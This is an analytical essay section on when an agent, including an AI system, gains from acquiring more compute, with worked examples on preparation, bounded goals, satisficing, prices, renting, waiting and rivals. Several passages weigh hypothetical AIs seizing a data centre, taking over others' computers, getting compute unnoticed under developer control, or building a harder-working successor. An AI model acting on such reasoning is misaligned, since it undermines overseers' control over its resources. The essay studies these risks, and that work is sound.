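Preparation can also make a faster machine less useful. With the same 2.30 seconds of warning, a machine with k = 2 would reach 99, so the doubling now adds 9.0. With ten seconds of warning, the slow machine is almost certain to succeed, and the doubling adds less than 0.005. But preparation reduces the value of speed in this way only if the agent can predict its problems. If ten different problems are equally likely to come next, 2.30 seconds of preparation saves 2.3 on either machine, and the doubling is still worth 13.0.

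Horvitz points out that an agent expecting future problems may do better to stop thinking about the present one early and start preparing. Suppose the agent with k = 1 knows that a second, final problem will arrive three seconds after the first. It would normally think about the first for 2.30 seconds. If it stops after 1.61 seconds, it loses 3.1 on the first problem, because its chance of success falls from 90 to 80 percent, but the 0.69 seconds it gains for preparation save it 6.9 on the second. The value of a computation therefore depends on the agent's horizon even when its hardware never changes.

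Over longer periods, the agent can store partial results and return to them whenever it is idle. It can also prepare for problems several steps ahead, and Horvitz suggests discounting the value of results it will need only in the distant future. Planning all this perfectly is intractable in general. In *Investigations of Continual Computation*, Shahaf and Horvitz later examined how agents should divide their time between current and possible future problems, including problems that share subtasks, and offered approximate methods.

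Rough predictions can still be useful. Horvitz built a simple statistical model from 95,000 page visits on the MSNBC news site and tested it on another 6,000. A browser using the model would have had to fetch about 15 pages in advance to have an even chance of holding the one the reader opened next. Prediction is easier for diagnostic programs. While a doctor or mechanic carries out a test, the program can work out what to recommend after each possible result. It already has the probabilities of those results because it used them to choose the test.

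Language models can prepare in a similar way. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, split mathematics problems into background text and a question, and let models draw inferences from the text before they saw the question. Once the question arrived, the models needed about a fifth as much computation to reach the same accuracy, not counting the computation they had done beforehand. When there were ten questions about the same text, total computation per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, with computation while the user waits weighted ten times as heavily as computation in advance. Preparation was less worthwhile with fewer questions, just as buying a processor is less worthwhile for an agent that will use it less.

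Lin and colleagues found that preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the text. When models could use a lot of computation after seeing the question, preparing sometimes gave slightly worse results. They also found that running five preparations in parallel generally worked better than running ten.

Preparing for the wrong thing can do harm as well as waste time. *IdleSpec* (2026) compares three ways for an AI agent to use the time before its next observation arrives: summarising what has happened, reflecting on its latest action, and making conditional plans for what it might observe. Only planning was consistently as good as or better than doing nothing. Reflection sometimes lowered accuracy, for instance because the agent mistook a correct action for an error and carried that misjudgment into later decisions. The worked example assumes that more thinking never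 makes an answer worse, so it would overstate the value of capacity to an agent that reflects in this way.

According to *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026), large installations that run AI models typically use 10 to 45 percent of their processors' capacity, mostly because the processors sit idle between requests. The paper proposes using these gaps to answer questions that users are likely to repeat as new data comes in. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes an assistant that uses the time between a user's messages to predict what the user will need and gather information about it. An agent with that much idle capacity could do at least twice as much thinking without acquiring more hardware, provided it could find something useful to think about.

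## Bounded and unbounded goals

Further thought can stop being useful to an agent because it no longer improves the agent's decisions, or because the agent's goal is so nearly achieved that better decisions hardly help. Writers on instrumental goals mostly discuss the second case. A goal is unbounded if more resources can always serve it further, by an amount that matters to the agent. But even with an unbounded goal, an agent can face decisions that thought barely improves. And if nothing else competes for its resources, an agent with a very modest goal may keep finding uses for thought.

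### How much thinking a decision can absorb

In symbols, Hay and colleagues' limit on the best policy's expected number of computations, the value of perfect information divided by c, is

E[N] ≤ ( E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ ) / c

Here Uᵢ is the utility that action i would actually produce, and μᵢ is the agent's estimate of it before computing. The bound holds because the agent could always stop immediately, so under the best policy the expected improvement in its decision must at least equal the expected cost, c·E[N]. That improvement can't exceed what the agent would gain from knowing every Uᵢ.

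This is an average, and in one of their examples the number of simulations in a single run has no upper limit. The known action succeeds half the time, and the unknown one succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the agent should continue whenever its counts of successes and failures differ by at most one. From a tie, the chance of another tie two simulations later is 4/9. So no fixed number of simulations is sure to be enough, although the chance of ten more ties in a row is only about 0.03 percent.

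When the unknown action could have any success rate from 0 to 1, as in the earliest example, the number of simulations in any run is also limited. Let λ be the known action's success rate. After n simulations, one more can improve the decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), whatever the results so far. Once this bound falls to c, the cost of a simulation, no single further simulation is worth running, and Hay and colleagues show that a longer series isn't either. So the agent never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. This limit is highest when λ is 1/2, which gives the earlier limit of 1/(4c) − 3. That is 22 simulations when c is 0.01 and 247 when c is 0.001.

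The extra simulations can't add much. An agent that knew the second action's success rate exactly would choose that action whenever the rate was above 1/2. It would succeed 62.5 percent of the time on average instead of 50, so no amount of simulation can add more than 0.125. Perfect information in the theorem's sense is worth 0.25 because it also includes how each action will turn out on this occasion, which simulations can't reveal. With 0.02 deducted per simulation, the agent already expects 0.563 after deductions, so even without the deductions, simulations would add at most another 0.062.

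This limit applies to each decision separately. An agent with a thousand such decisions ahead could gain up to 62 in total from free simulations, so the total gain can be large over a long horizon even if the limit per decision is low.

### Raising the stakes

Caring more about each decision might also make up for it. In Hay and colleagues' set-up, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing c by 1,000, so the ceiling on the number of computations rises a thousandfold. How much more the agent would gain from faster hardware depends on how quickly its answers approach the best attainable one as it thinks longer.

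The earlier agent's chance of success after w units of work is 1 − e^(−w), and the cost of a second stays at 10. If the prize for success rises from 100 to 10,000, the agent does 6.91 units of work on the slowest machine instead of 2.30, and the first doubling of speed is worth 36 instead of 13. A hundredfold increase in the prize therefore makes the doubling less than three times as valuable. Each tenfold increase leads the agent to do another 2.30 units of work, and the doubling saves 5 on each unit, so the value of the doubling rises by only 11.5.

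Suppose instead that the chance of success rises more slowly with work w, as w/(1 + w). Each halving of the chance of failure then roughly doubles the total work required, whereas under the exponential curve it always adds 0.69 units. With a prize of S and a machine of speed k, the best amount of work is √(Sk/10) − 1, and the agent's expected net gain is (√S − √(10/k))².

| Chance of success | Prize | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 2 | Gain from doubling |
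|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−w) | 100 | 67.0 | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 − e^(−w) | 10,000 | 9,920.9 | 9,957.0 | 36.1 |
| w/(1 + w) | 100 | 46.8 | 60.3 | 13.5 |
| w/(1 + w) | 10,000 | 9,377.5 | 9,557.8 | 180.2 |

With a prize of 100, the two agents would pay almost the same for a faster machine. With larger prizes, the amounts diverge, because the value of doubling the machine's speed grows with the logarithm of the prize when returns are exponential and with its square root when returns are slow. If a doubling costs 200 and the agent has only one decision to make, it should buy the doubling when the prize is above about 12,000 with slow returns, or above 10¹⁸ with exponential returns.

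All this assumes that a second of delay still subtracts only 10. Higher stakes often make delay more harmful too, as when a patient's life is in greater danger. If the loss per second rose in proportion to the prize, every value would rise a hundredfold, and the first doubling would be worth about 1,300 under exponential returns.

Both curves describe real systems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which suits an agent that can check a batch of answers. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. But the average failure rate over all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power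 of n, n^(−b), because the easy problems were soon solved and the hard ones remained. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average success rate is exactly n/(n + 1), which is the slower curve in the table.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent b depends on how many problems have a tiny chance of success. The more such problems there are, the smaller b is and the more slowly the failure rate falls. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also derives a power law from the spread of difficulties. For large prizes, the value of a doubling grows roughly as S^(1/(1+b)), so a hundredfold increase in the prize makes the doubling about ten times as valuable if b is 1, and about 22 times if b is 1/2. An agent facing a single problem of unknown difficulty may be in the same position, because its uncertainty covers a range of difficulties just as a mixture of problems does.

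In the simulations of *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the compute a model uses, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds two points, it is worth 2 when the prize is 100 and 200 when the prize is 10,000, so the value of speed grows in proportion to the prize. Accuracy can rise this way only over a limited range, since it can't exceed 100 percent.

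An agent can care enormously about its goal and still have little use for faster thinking. The value of faster thinking depends on the size of the goal and on how the benefit of thinking changes as the agent does more of it, and the agent may know much less about the second.

### Compute as material

So far the agent has used compute to choose better actions (decision use). In production use, compute directly produces what the agent wants. Bostrom mentions an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely. Even if this agent already knew the best algorithm and had no decisions left worth thinking about, it would still want a second processor so that it could calculate more digits.

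An agent that wants to run as many simulated lives as possible is in a similar position. Suppose each processor can run ten lives, and building one uses resources that would otherwise have supported four. The agent gains six lives from each processor, including the millionth. Its demand for compute doesn't depend on the value of computation, since it would be just as strong if every decision the agent faced were trivial.

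A paperclip maker's processors, by contrast, help only by finding better ways to make paperclips, and the metal in them could have become wire. Even if the agent wants paperclips without limit, it should stop adding processors when the next one would yield fewer extra paperclips through better planning than the same resources would produce directly.

Bostrom argues that decision use could absorb unlimited resources too. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. It could gather matter from elsewhere to build defences around the region and computers that work out better ways of using the resources inside it. Although the returns may decline steeply, he expects acquiring more resources to keep getting easier, so the process "might well continue indefinitely".

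Whether it does depends on whether gains or costs decline faster. Suppose the first expansion gains 100 and costs 10, and each later one gains half as much as the one before and costs a tenth less. The agent should stop after four, because the fifth would gain 6.25 and cost 6.56. If costs also halved each time, it would never have a reason to stop. The agent that runs simulated lives doesn't need falling costs to keep expanding, because its gains stay the same.

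### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and to correct any mistake. It could keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a chapter of his later book *Superintelligence*, omits this condition. In its version, an agent that has apparently made ten paperclips always finds it more valuable to become more certain of this than to stop.

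A tiny penalty for each test is enough to make the agent stop testing. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 1/2 probability that something is wrong, each test (with any repairs) halves that probability, and each test carries a penalty of a millionth of the value of success. The first test reduces the probability by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on. The eighteenth reduces it by 1.9 millionths and is worth running, but the nineteenth would reduce it by only 0.95 millionths. The agent therefore stops after 18 tests, when the probability is about one in 524,000. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, it would run 28 tests.

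This agent has almost no use for better hardware. A processor that halved the cost of each test would be worth less than 10 millionths as much to it as success, and one that made testing free would be worth less than 20 millionths as much. The agent would buy either processor only if the price was below that processor's value to it.

The example optimistically assumes that every test catches half the remaining errors. If the agent is looking at its paperclips through a faulty camera, looking again may not help. It might need a new kind of test, and perhaps greater intelligence to devise one. But if its doubt is stuck at one in a thousand, removing that doubt is worth at most a thousandth of the value of success.

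Risk can stop the agent even when testing uses up nothing it cares about. When its doubt has fallen to one in 524,000, it should refuse any plan with a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the paperclips. Taking over other people's computers to run more tests could easily carry that much risk, since the owners might object.

### When nothing competes

*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the opposite case with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so it can never get more than 1. But the broom maximises *expected* utility, so even if it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it will look for ways to use any spare resources to become slightly surer. It might keep fetching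 water in case the cauldron has a leak.

In the slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares notes that a 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron has higher expected utility than a 99.9 percent chance. The difference is only 0.0009, but a maximiser has no threshold below which it ignores a gain. Multiplying all its utilities by a million wouldn't change its choices. It will pursue a gain of 0.0009 if doing so loses less than 0.0009 elsewhere, and the broom loses nothing, because neither a flooded workshop nor wasted effort lowers its utility.

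So a ceiling on utility doesn't make a goal bounded in the sense the argument needs. Whether a small gain matters depends on what the agent would have to give up for it, so we can't judge the premise that gains don't run out separately from the premise about what the agent must give up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to agents with many wants in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a set of wants can't be satisfied if even one of them can't be, even if others, such as the human want for oxygen, can. An AI with many complicated goals would have a use for all the resources it could get if just one of those goals were insatiable. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red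 and to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

This argument is convincing if the agent can get the resources safely, but much weaker if the agent has to gamble what it already has. Suppose 99 percent of an agent's possible utility comes from wants it has already satisfied, and the rest from an open-ended want that seizing a data centre would fulfil. If it would lose everything by failing, it should try only when its chance of success is above 99 percent. An agent with only the open-ended want would have nothing to lose by trying.

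Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes using this effect deliberately. Developers would find out what an AI wants that is easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, and provide it as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. One drawback described in the post is that if 90 percent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is ambitious, satisfying the 90 percent leaves the ambitious part to direct its behaviour. The post adds that the satisfied wants would still make the AI much more averse to being caught. The remaining ambition would therefore matter most when the AI thought it could get more compute without anyone noticing or objecting.

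### Satisficing

Perhaps an agent could stop once the outcome is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains that agents with limited information, time and computation look for solutions that are adequate under those limits rather than the best possible ones.

In the worked example with a prize of 100, the slowest machine gives the agent 67.0 per decision and the next one gives 80.0. A satisficer that needs only 60 has no reason to upgrade. One that needs 75 has a reason to buy the first doubling but not a second. A satisficer may therefore seek more compute, but only until it reaches its target.

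In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) doubts that a satisficer, an agent that aims only for enough of some quantity, would stay one. A maximiser will on average get at least as much of that quantity, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer can rewrite itself, an easy way to reach its target is to become a maximiser and let the new version work out the details.

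A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips who is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she turns down the offer. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so she expects 8.5 and misses her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for ten and expect 9, which meets her target. Another commenter replies that Sally could achieve the same by choosing her whole plan in advance, without rewriting herself.

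The example works because Sally is below her target. A satisficer above its target gains nothing, by its own standard, from becoming a maximiser or buying a faster processor, but it has no objection to either. If several plans are good enough, its choice between them has to depend on something else, such as the order in which it thinks of them. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that satisficing alone doesn't rule out acquiring compute, which is a weaker conclusion than his title suggests.

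An agent that is content with an *average* of nine paperclips should accept a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten million, since the average is ten. It could avoid such gambles by counting every outcome above nine as exactly nine and maximising the average of this capped count. It would then prefer to make nine paperclips reliably, but it would also have a reason to keep checking them, like the agent that wants 32. Other bounded utility functions never stop rising. If x paperclips are worth x/(x + 1), utility stays below 1, but the tenth paperclip still adds about 0.009 and each later one adds a smaller amount.

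In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the related worry that an AI that doesn't try very hard may find that the easiest way to finish its work is to build another AI that does, just as a very lazy person would have a good reason to create a hard-working servant if that were easy. They also predict that training would produce only superficial laziness, because steering the world in some direction is a simpler pattern of planning than steering it a little and not too much. The first point follows from the agent's preferences if building such an AI is easy. The prediction about training is a conjecture about which habits of mind are stable, and they offer it as a lesson from past research, not as something they can derive.

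A system told to account for the compute it uses may still keep searching after it finds an adequate result. In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which language models choose settings for physics simulations, experts found cases where a model reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the optimal one, despite explicit instructions that every attempt added to the compute used. In other cases, models stopped too soon and missed solutions that required less compute.

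A designer could instead build a penalty for thinking into the goal. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes a proposal to subtract some utility for every bit that flips inside the system, with a penalty that starts very low and rises steeply as the system does more processing. The details affect which improvements are valuable to the agent. Suppose the agent in the worked example loses 10 per unit of work instead of 10 per second. It then expects 67.0 on every machine, so a faster processor is worth nothing to it, but an algorithm that needs half as many steps is still worth 13.0. If the penalty covers only processing inside the system, the agent can avoid it by having another machine do the thinking.

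### Goals with an end date

In his slides, Soares contrasts the broom's goal with what he calls a task, a goal bounded in space, time, how far it can be fulfilled and the effort it takes. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* similarly describes tasks that an AI can accomplish once and for all, in limited space and time and with limited effort.

An end date eliminates some uses for compute. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips on a table at noon, checking or defending them after noon achieves nothing. But the goal's wording has to set a real end date. "Deliver the milk as soon as possible" pushes the agent to be quick but still lets it keep checking afterwards that the milk arrived. If the goal is to make 32 paperclips every day, each day's task ends, but the agent may still face an endless series of decisions, so acquiring a faster machine could eventually be worthwhile.

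A deadline can make compute more valuable until the deadline passes. In the earlier example, replacing the steady penalty for time with a deadline one second away raised the value of the first doubling from 13.0 to 23.3. An agent with ten minutes to finish an important task may want all the compute it can get in that time, as long as it gives up nothing else it values.

Only a limit on effort restrains the agent during that time, and the limit has to apply to the agent's subprocesses as well as its overall goal. Soares notes in MIRI's transcript that a system with a limited task may contain subprocesses with open-ended aims, such as one that optimises memory use. That subprocess could keep looking for more memory even if the task needed no more.

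## The price of compute and the alternatives to buying it

Even an agent with an unbounded goal and many hard decisions ahead has little reason to acquire compute if the price is too high, or if the same money would achieve more elsewhere. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition relies on resources becoming very cheap, but he also describes agents for which this doesn't happen.

### Nearly free, or not worth buying

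Bostrom imagines a superintelligence with no rivals that can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. It has to launch only one working probe, whose descendants then colonise much of the observable universe without needing more resources from the superintelligence. If the first probe takes resources worth 1,000 units to the superintelligence and each star system is worth only 0.001 units, a million systems make up for it, and the Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion stars. The probes stop spreading only when the universe's accelerating expansion carries the remaining matter out of reach.

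An agent without such technology may find it "not cost-effective to invest any present resources" in getting more. Bostrom says the same may hold for an agent that competes with others of similar power. If they already control the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise. He adds that nobody yet fully understands the strategy of an agent that is unsure whether it has powerful rivals. Even an agent that rules alone might choose not to develop a technology, because the technology could threaten the agent's stability or the agent has committed not to develop it.

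Acquisition takes so few resources in Bostrom's example because the probes build more probes. But an AI system that has to get its compute from today's suppliers must pay for every addition, because processors don't replicate themselves.

### What else the money could buy

Suppose an agent's output is C^0.2 × R^0.8, where C is its compute and R is everything else it uses, such as materials, factories and transport. Each costs 1 per unit, and the agent always wants more output. One more unit of compute adds 0.2 × output/C, and one more unit of anything else adds 0.8 × output/R. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, these two gains should be equal, which happens when R is four times C. The agent therefore spends 20 percent of its budget on compute, whatever the size of the budget.

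Unlimited ambition gives this agent a reason to seek a larger budget, and so eventually more compute, but it doesn't give compute priority over anything else. The agent's output would fall by 9 percent if it spent 40 percent of its budget on compute, and to zero if it spent everything on compute. Doubling C while R stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 percent. Doubling output through compute alone would take 32 times as much compute.

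The share stays at 20 percent at any price only because of the formula's particular form. In general, how the share responds to price depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose compute starts at 20 percent of the agent's spending and its price falls a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 2, compute easily replaces other inputs and its share rises to 96 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the agent soon runs short of the other inputs, and compute's share falls to 2.4 percent.

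Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. The elasticity is 2.58 if all research compute counts as the input, but about zero if only experiments on the scale of the largest models count. In the second case, adding only compute or only researchers would do almost nothing to speed up research.

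### When each doubling costs more than the last

In the earlier repayment example, every doubling of speed cost 200, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 bought four. A constant price per doubling might suit an agent that can trade in its machine for a newer model, but not one that adds identical processors. Starting from one processor, that agent has to buy one more for the first doubling, two for the second, and four for the third.

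Suppose the doublings cost 200, 400, 800 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first is worth 1,305 and the second 826, so the agent should buy both. The third is worth 499 but costs 800, so the agent should stop after two.

Patience helps much less when each doubling costs more than the last. The fourth doubling repaid its price after 69 decisions when every doubling cost 200, but now takes 546. The agent that makes a thousand decisions a day and discounts by 5 percent a year would buy 22 doublings at a constant price, but buys 11 at rising prices. Those 11 doublings still make its machine 2,048 times as fast, so a very patient agent buys a lot of compute even when prices rise.

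### Owning and renting

An agent that rents compute pays only for the decisions it makes. Suppose the rent per decision is 1.5 percent of the purchase price, so that renting the first doubling costs 3, the second 6 and the third 12. An agent with one decision left should rent the first two doublings, which add 21.3 to its expected value for a total rent of 9, but it should not buy them. An agent can therefore benefit from renting without a long horizon, though one with more than 67 decisions ahead would pay less in total by buying the same two doublings.

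Renting also makes it cheaper to finish work quickly if the work divides cleanly into parts. Renting a hundred processors for one hour costs the same as renting one for a hundred hours, but produces the answer a hundred times sooner.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

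The price of renting an Nvidia H100 for an hour fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 at the end of 2025, according to figures published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Hourly prices for longer contracts rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to rapidly growing demand for Anthropic's Claude models and for open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital.

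By October 2026, the price of renting an H100 for an hour depended heavily on the seller and the terms of the sale. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon charged $6.88 for an hour on demand and $5.97 for an hour reserved in advance, up from $5.19 in August. Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rents in late November of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

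So compute became much cheaper to buy over several years, while the rent on an existing chip rose by about 40 percent in six months. Both can happen because new chips can offer better value even when there are too few chips of any kind to meet demand. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and says that contracts of three months or more typically require a quarter of the payment in advance. An agent that needs one afternoon of compute may then have to commit to several months of it, so its horizon matters again. The risk that rented compute becomes unavailable is also a reason to own some.

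### Asking someone else

Bostrom's agent with reliable expert advice does without extra intelligence because the adviser supplies the results. Suppose an adviser whose machine is 16 times as fast as the agent's will handle any problem for a fee of 10. The agent then expects 86.2 per decision after the fee, compared with 67.0 on its own machine. The table shows each option's total gain over doing nothing for an agent that weights its decisions equally.

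| Decisions ahead | Buy the best machine | Rent two doublings | Pay the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| 20 | 61 | 246 | 385 |
| 100 | 1,530 | 1,230 | 1,923 |
| 1,000 | 26,229 | 12,304 | 19,229 |

The third row also applies to the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, whose future counts for as much as 100 undiscounted decisions. It should pay the adviser and buy no compute, instead of buying two doublings. But if one answer in ten is worthless, the gain from advice roughly halves, to less than 1,000, and the agent should go back to buying compute. So Bostrom's condition that the advice be *reliable* is essential. An agent may also need considerable intelligence of its own to tell good advice from bad.

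Delegation reduces the agent's own demand for compute, but not necessarily total demand. The adviser still needs a fast machine, and if a thousand agents each pay it 10 per question, it has a strong reason to get a faster one.

The sea squirt goes further and gets rid of capacity it already has. Once the larva has fixed itself to a rock, it has few decisions left that call for a brain, and a brain uses energy even when there is nothing to decide. Upkeep and resale value give an artificial agent a similar reason to shed compute. If keeping a faster machine costs 6 per decision, and the remaining decisions are so easy that the extra speed is worth only 2 on each, the agent should sell it. An agent that values thinking highly during a difficult period may therefore shed compute when the period ends.

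### Waiting

Computers improve, so an agent with a long calculation may finish sooner if it waits to buy a faster machine. In the light-hearted 1999 note *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when waiting helps. They assume that the computing speed a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, as in Moore's law, and that the agent buys one machine and uses it until the job is done.

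Let N be the number of months the job would take on a machine bought today. If the agent waits s months before buying, the machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job ends after

T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months in total. The first term grows by one month for every month of waiting. At the start, the second term shrinks by N × (ln 2)/18 months for every month of waiting. Waiting helps only if the second term shrinks faster than the first grows, which requires

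N > 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

For a longer job that would take N months today, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, and the job then takes 26 months on the new machine. A job that would take 41.2 months today should start after a year, and will finish 3.25 months earlier than if it started at once. A 100-month job should start after 35 months and will finish 39 months earlier.

*Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument, but adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. At the rate Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, a job would be worth postponing if it took longer than about 30 months, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 39. Better algorithms can lower this threshold. If they also cut the compute a job needs by two-thirds each year, and the agent couldn't change its algorithm after starting, the threshold would be about eight months.

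The result assumes that the agent must keep the machine it buys. An agent that rents can start immediately and move the job to faster machines as they appear. If a constant monthly rent always pays for the newest machine, an N-month job takes 26 × ln(1 + N/26) months. The 41.2-month job then takes under 25 months, compared with 38 for the agent that waits and buys. Waiting never helps the renting agent finish sooner, though it might save money if rents are falling. Rents rose in the winter of 2025–26, and an agent that put off signing an H100 contract from October to April would have paid about 40 percent more.

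### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, apply similar reasoning to civilizations that could wait for more than a trillion years. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. The radiation that fills the universe is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will eventually cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilization that saved its energy until then could perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures with it.

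They suggest that advanced civilizations may therefore be "aestivating", or sleeping through a hot season, which could explain why we see no sign of them. The wait would eventually end, because the universe's temperature levels off after about 1.4 trillion years.

The number of erasures per unit of energy doubles only about every 14 billion years, so such a wait is pointless for an agent that discounts the future by more than about one part in 20 billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization could pause its minds so the wait would seem to take no time. They also expect that civilizations with high discount rates would rarely undertake projects as slow as interstellar expansion.

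Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting gains nothing until very late. A civilization can run an engine between two bodies at different temperatures and use its work to push the disorder from erased bits into the cooler body, instead of releasing it into the background radiation. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, and is the same today as in a trillion years. Today's universe is full of temperature differences, for example between stars and the cold gas around them.

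On their account, a civilization has a reason to wait only once it controls all accessible matter and has used up every thermodynamic difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to take control of matter, even inert matter, which it could make into containers for background radiation, creating new places to put disorder. Their objection seems decisive against waiting to compute, at least within the simple thermodynamics that both papers use, but it changes little about acquisition. Sandberg and colleagues' civilizations also expand before they sleep, so both papers give a patient agent with large ambitions a reason to acquire resources early.

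### Rivals

Waiting is more dangerous when others want the same resources. Sandberg and colleagues have to assume that a sleeping civilization can defend its territory, and they note that expanding early lets a civilization pre-empt later ones. On a smaller scale, if there is a 1 percent chance each month that someone else takes the last available machines, an agent that waits 35 months has a 30 percent chance of ending up with none.

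Rivals can also make compute worth buying when it would otherwise be useless. Suppose two agents race to solve a problem, the first to succeed wins 100, and each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. With equal machines, each expects to win 50 on average. If one doubles its speed, its chance rises to two-thirds and its expected winnings rise by 16.7. If the other has already doubled, catching up also adds 16.7. If a machine twice as fast costs 10, each agent should therefore buy one whatever the other does, and both end up with the same chances as before but 10 poorer. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with no rivals would not have this kind of reason for developing technology.

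However, the purchases of all these agents push up the price. If the price doubled, the output-maximising agent with a 20 percent share for compute would buy half as much, and its output would fall by 13 percent. The more agents find compute useful, the less likely it is that any of them can get it for almost nothing. Bostrom's single superintelligence avoids this problem because no other agent bids against it.

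### Returns to research on algorithms

A better algorithm can substitute for a faster processor, but if nobody has discovered it yet, the agent has to pay for the research before it can benefit. It therefore needs a long enough horizon to recover the cost of the research, even when it can rent compute by the hour. An agent with one decision left might rent a thousand processors, but it should not start a research programme.

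Economists summarise the productivity of such research with a number r, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is 1, it takes twice as much, like the 200, 400 and 800 in the purchase example.

Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for recent AI systems, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes the systems about 2.1 times as efficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Ho and Whitfill, whose figures Tadepalli lists for comparison, get 1.89 for language models. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate 0.825 for computer chess, the field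 with the best data. For programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems, their 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 6.9.

These differences affect how much research is worth doing. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency costs 200 in research and the agent has a discount factor of 0.99.

| Estimate of r | Cost of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Tadepalli, low end) | 4.7 | 1 |
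| 0.825 (Erdil and colleagues, chess) | 2.3 | 2 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli, central) | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 1.4 | 3 |
| 2.52 (Tadepalli, high end) | 1.3 | 3 |

Much of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. The lowest rate Tadepalli uses, about 9 percent a year, comes from Gundlach and colleagues' study of progress between 2012 and 2023. They accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, but almost all of it depended on changes that help more at larger scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If they are right, better algorithms are a poor substitute for compute, because an agent with little hardware would miss most of the benefit.

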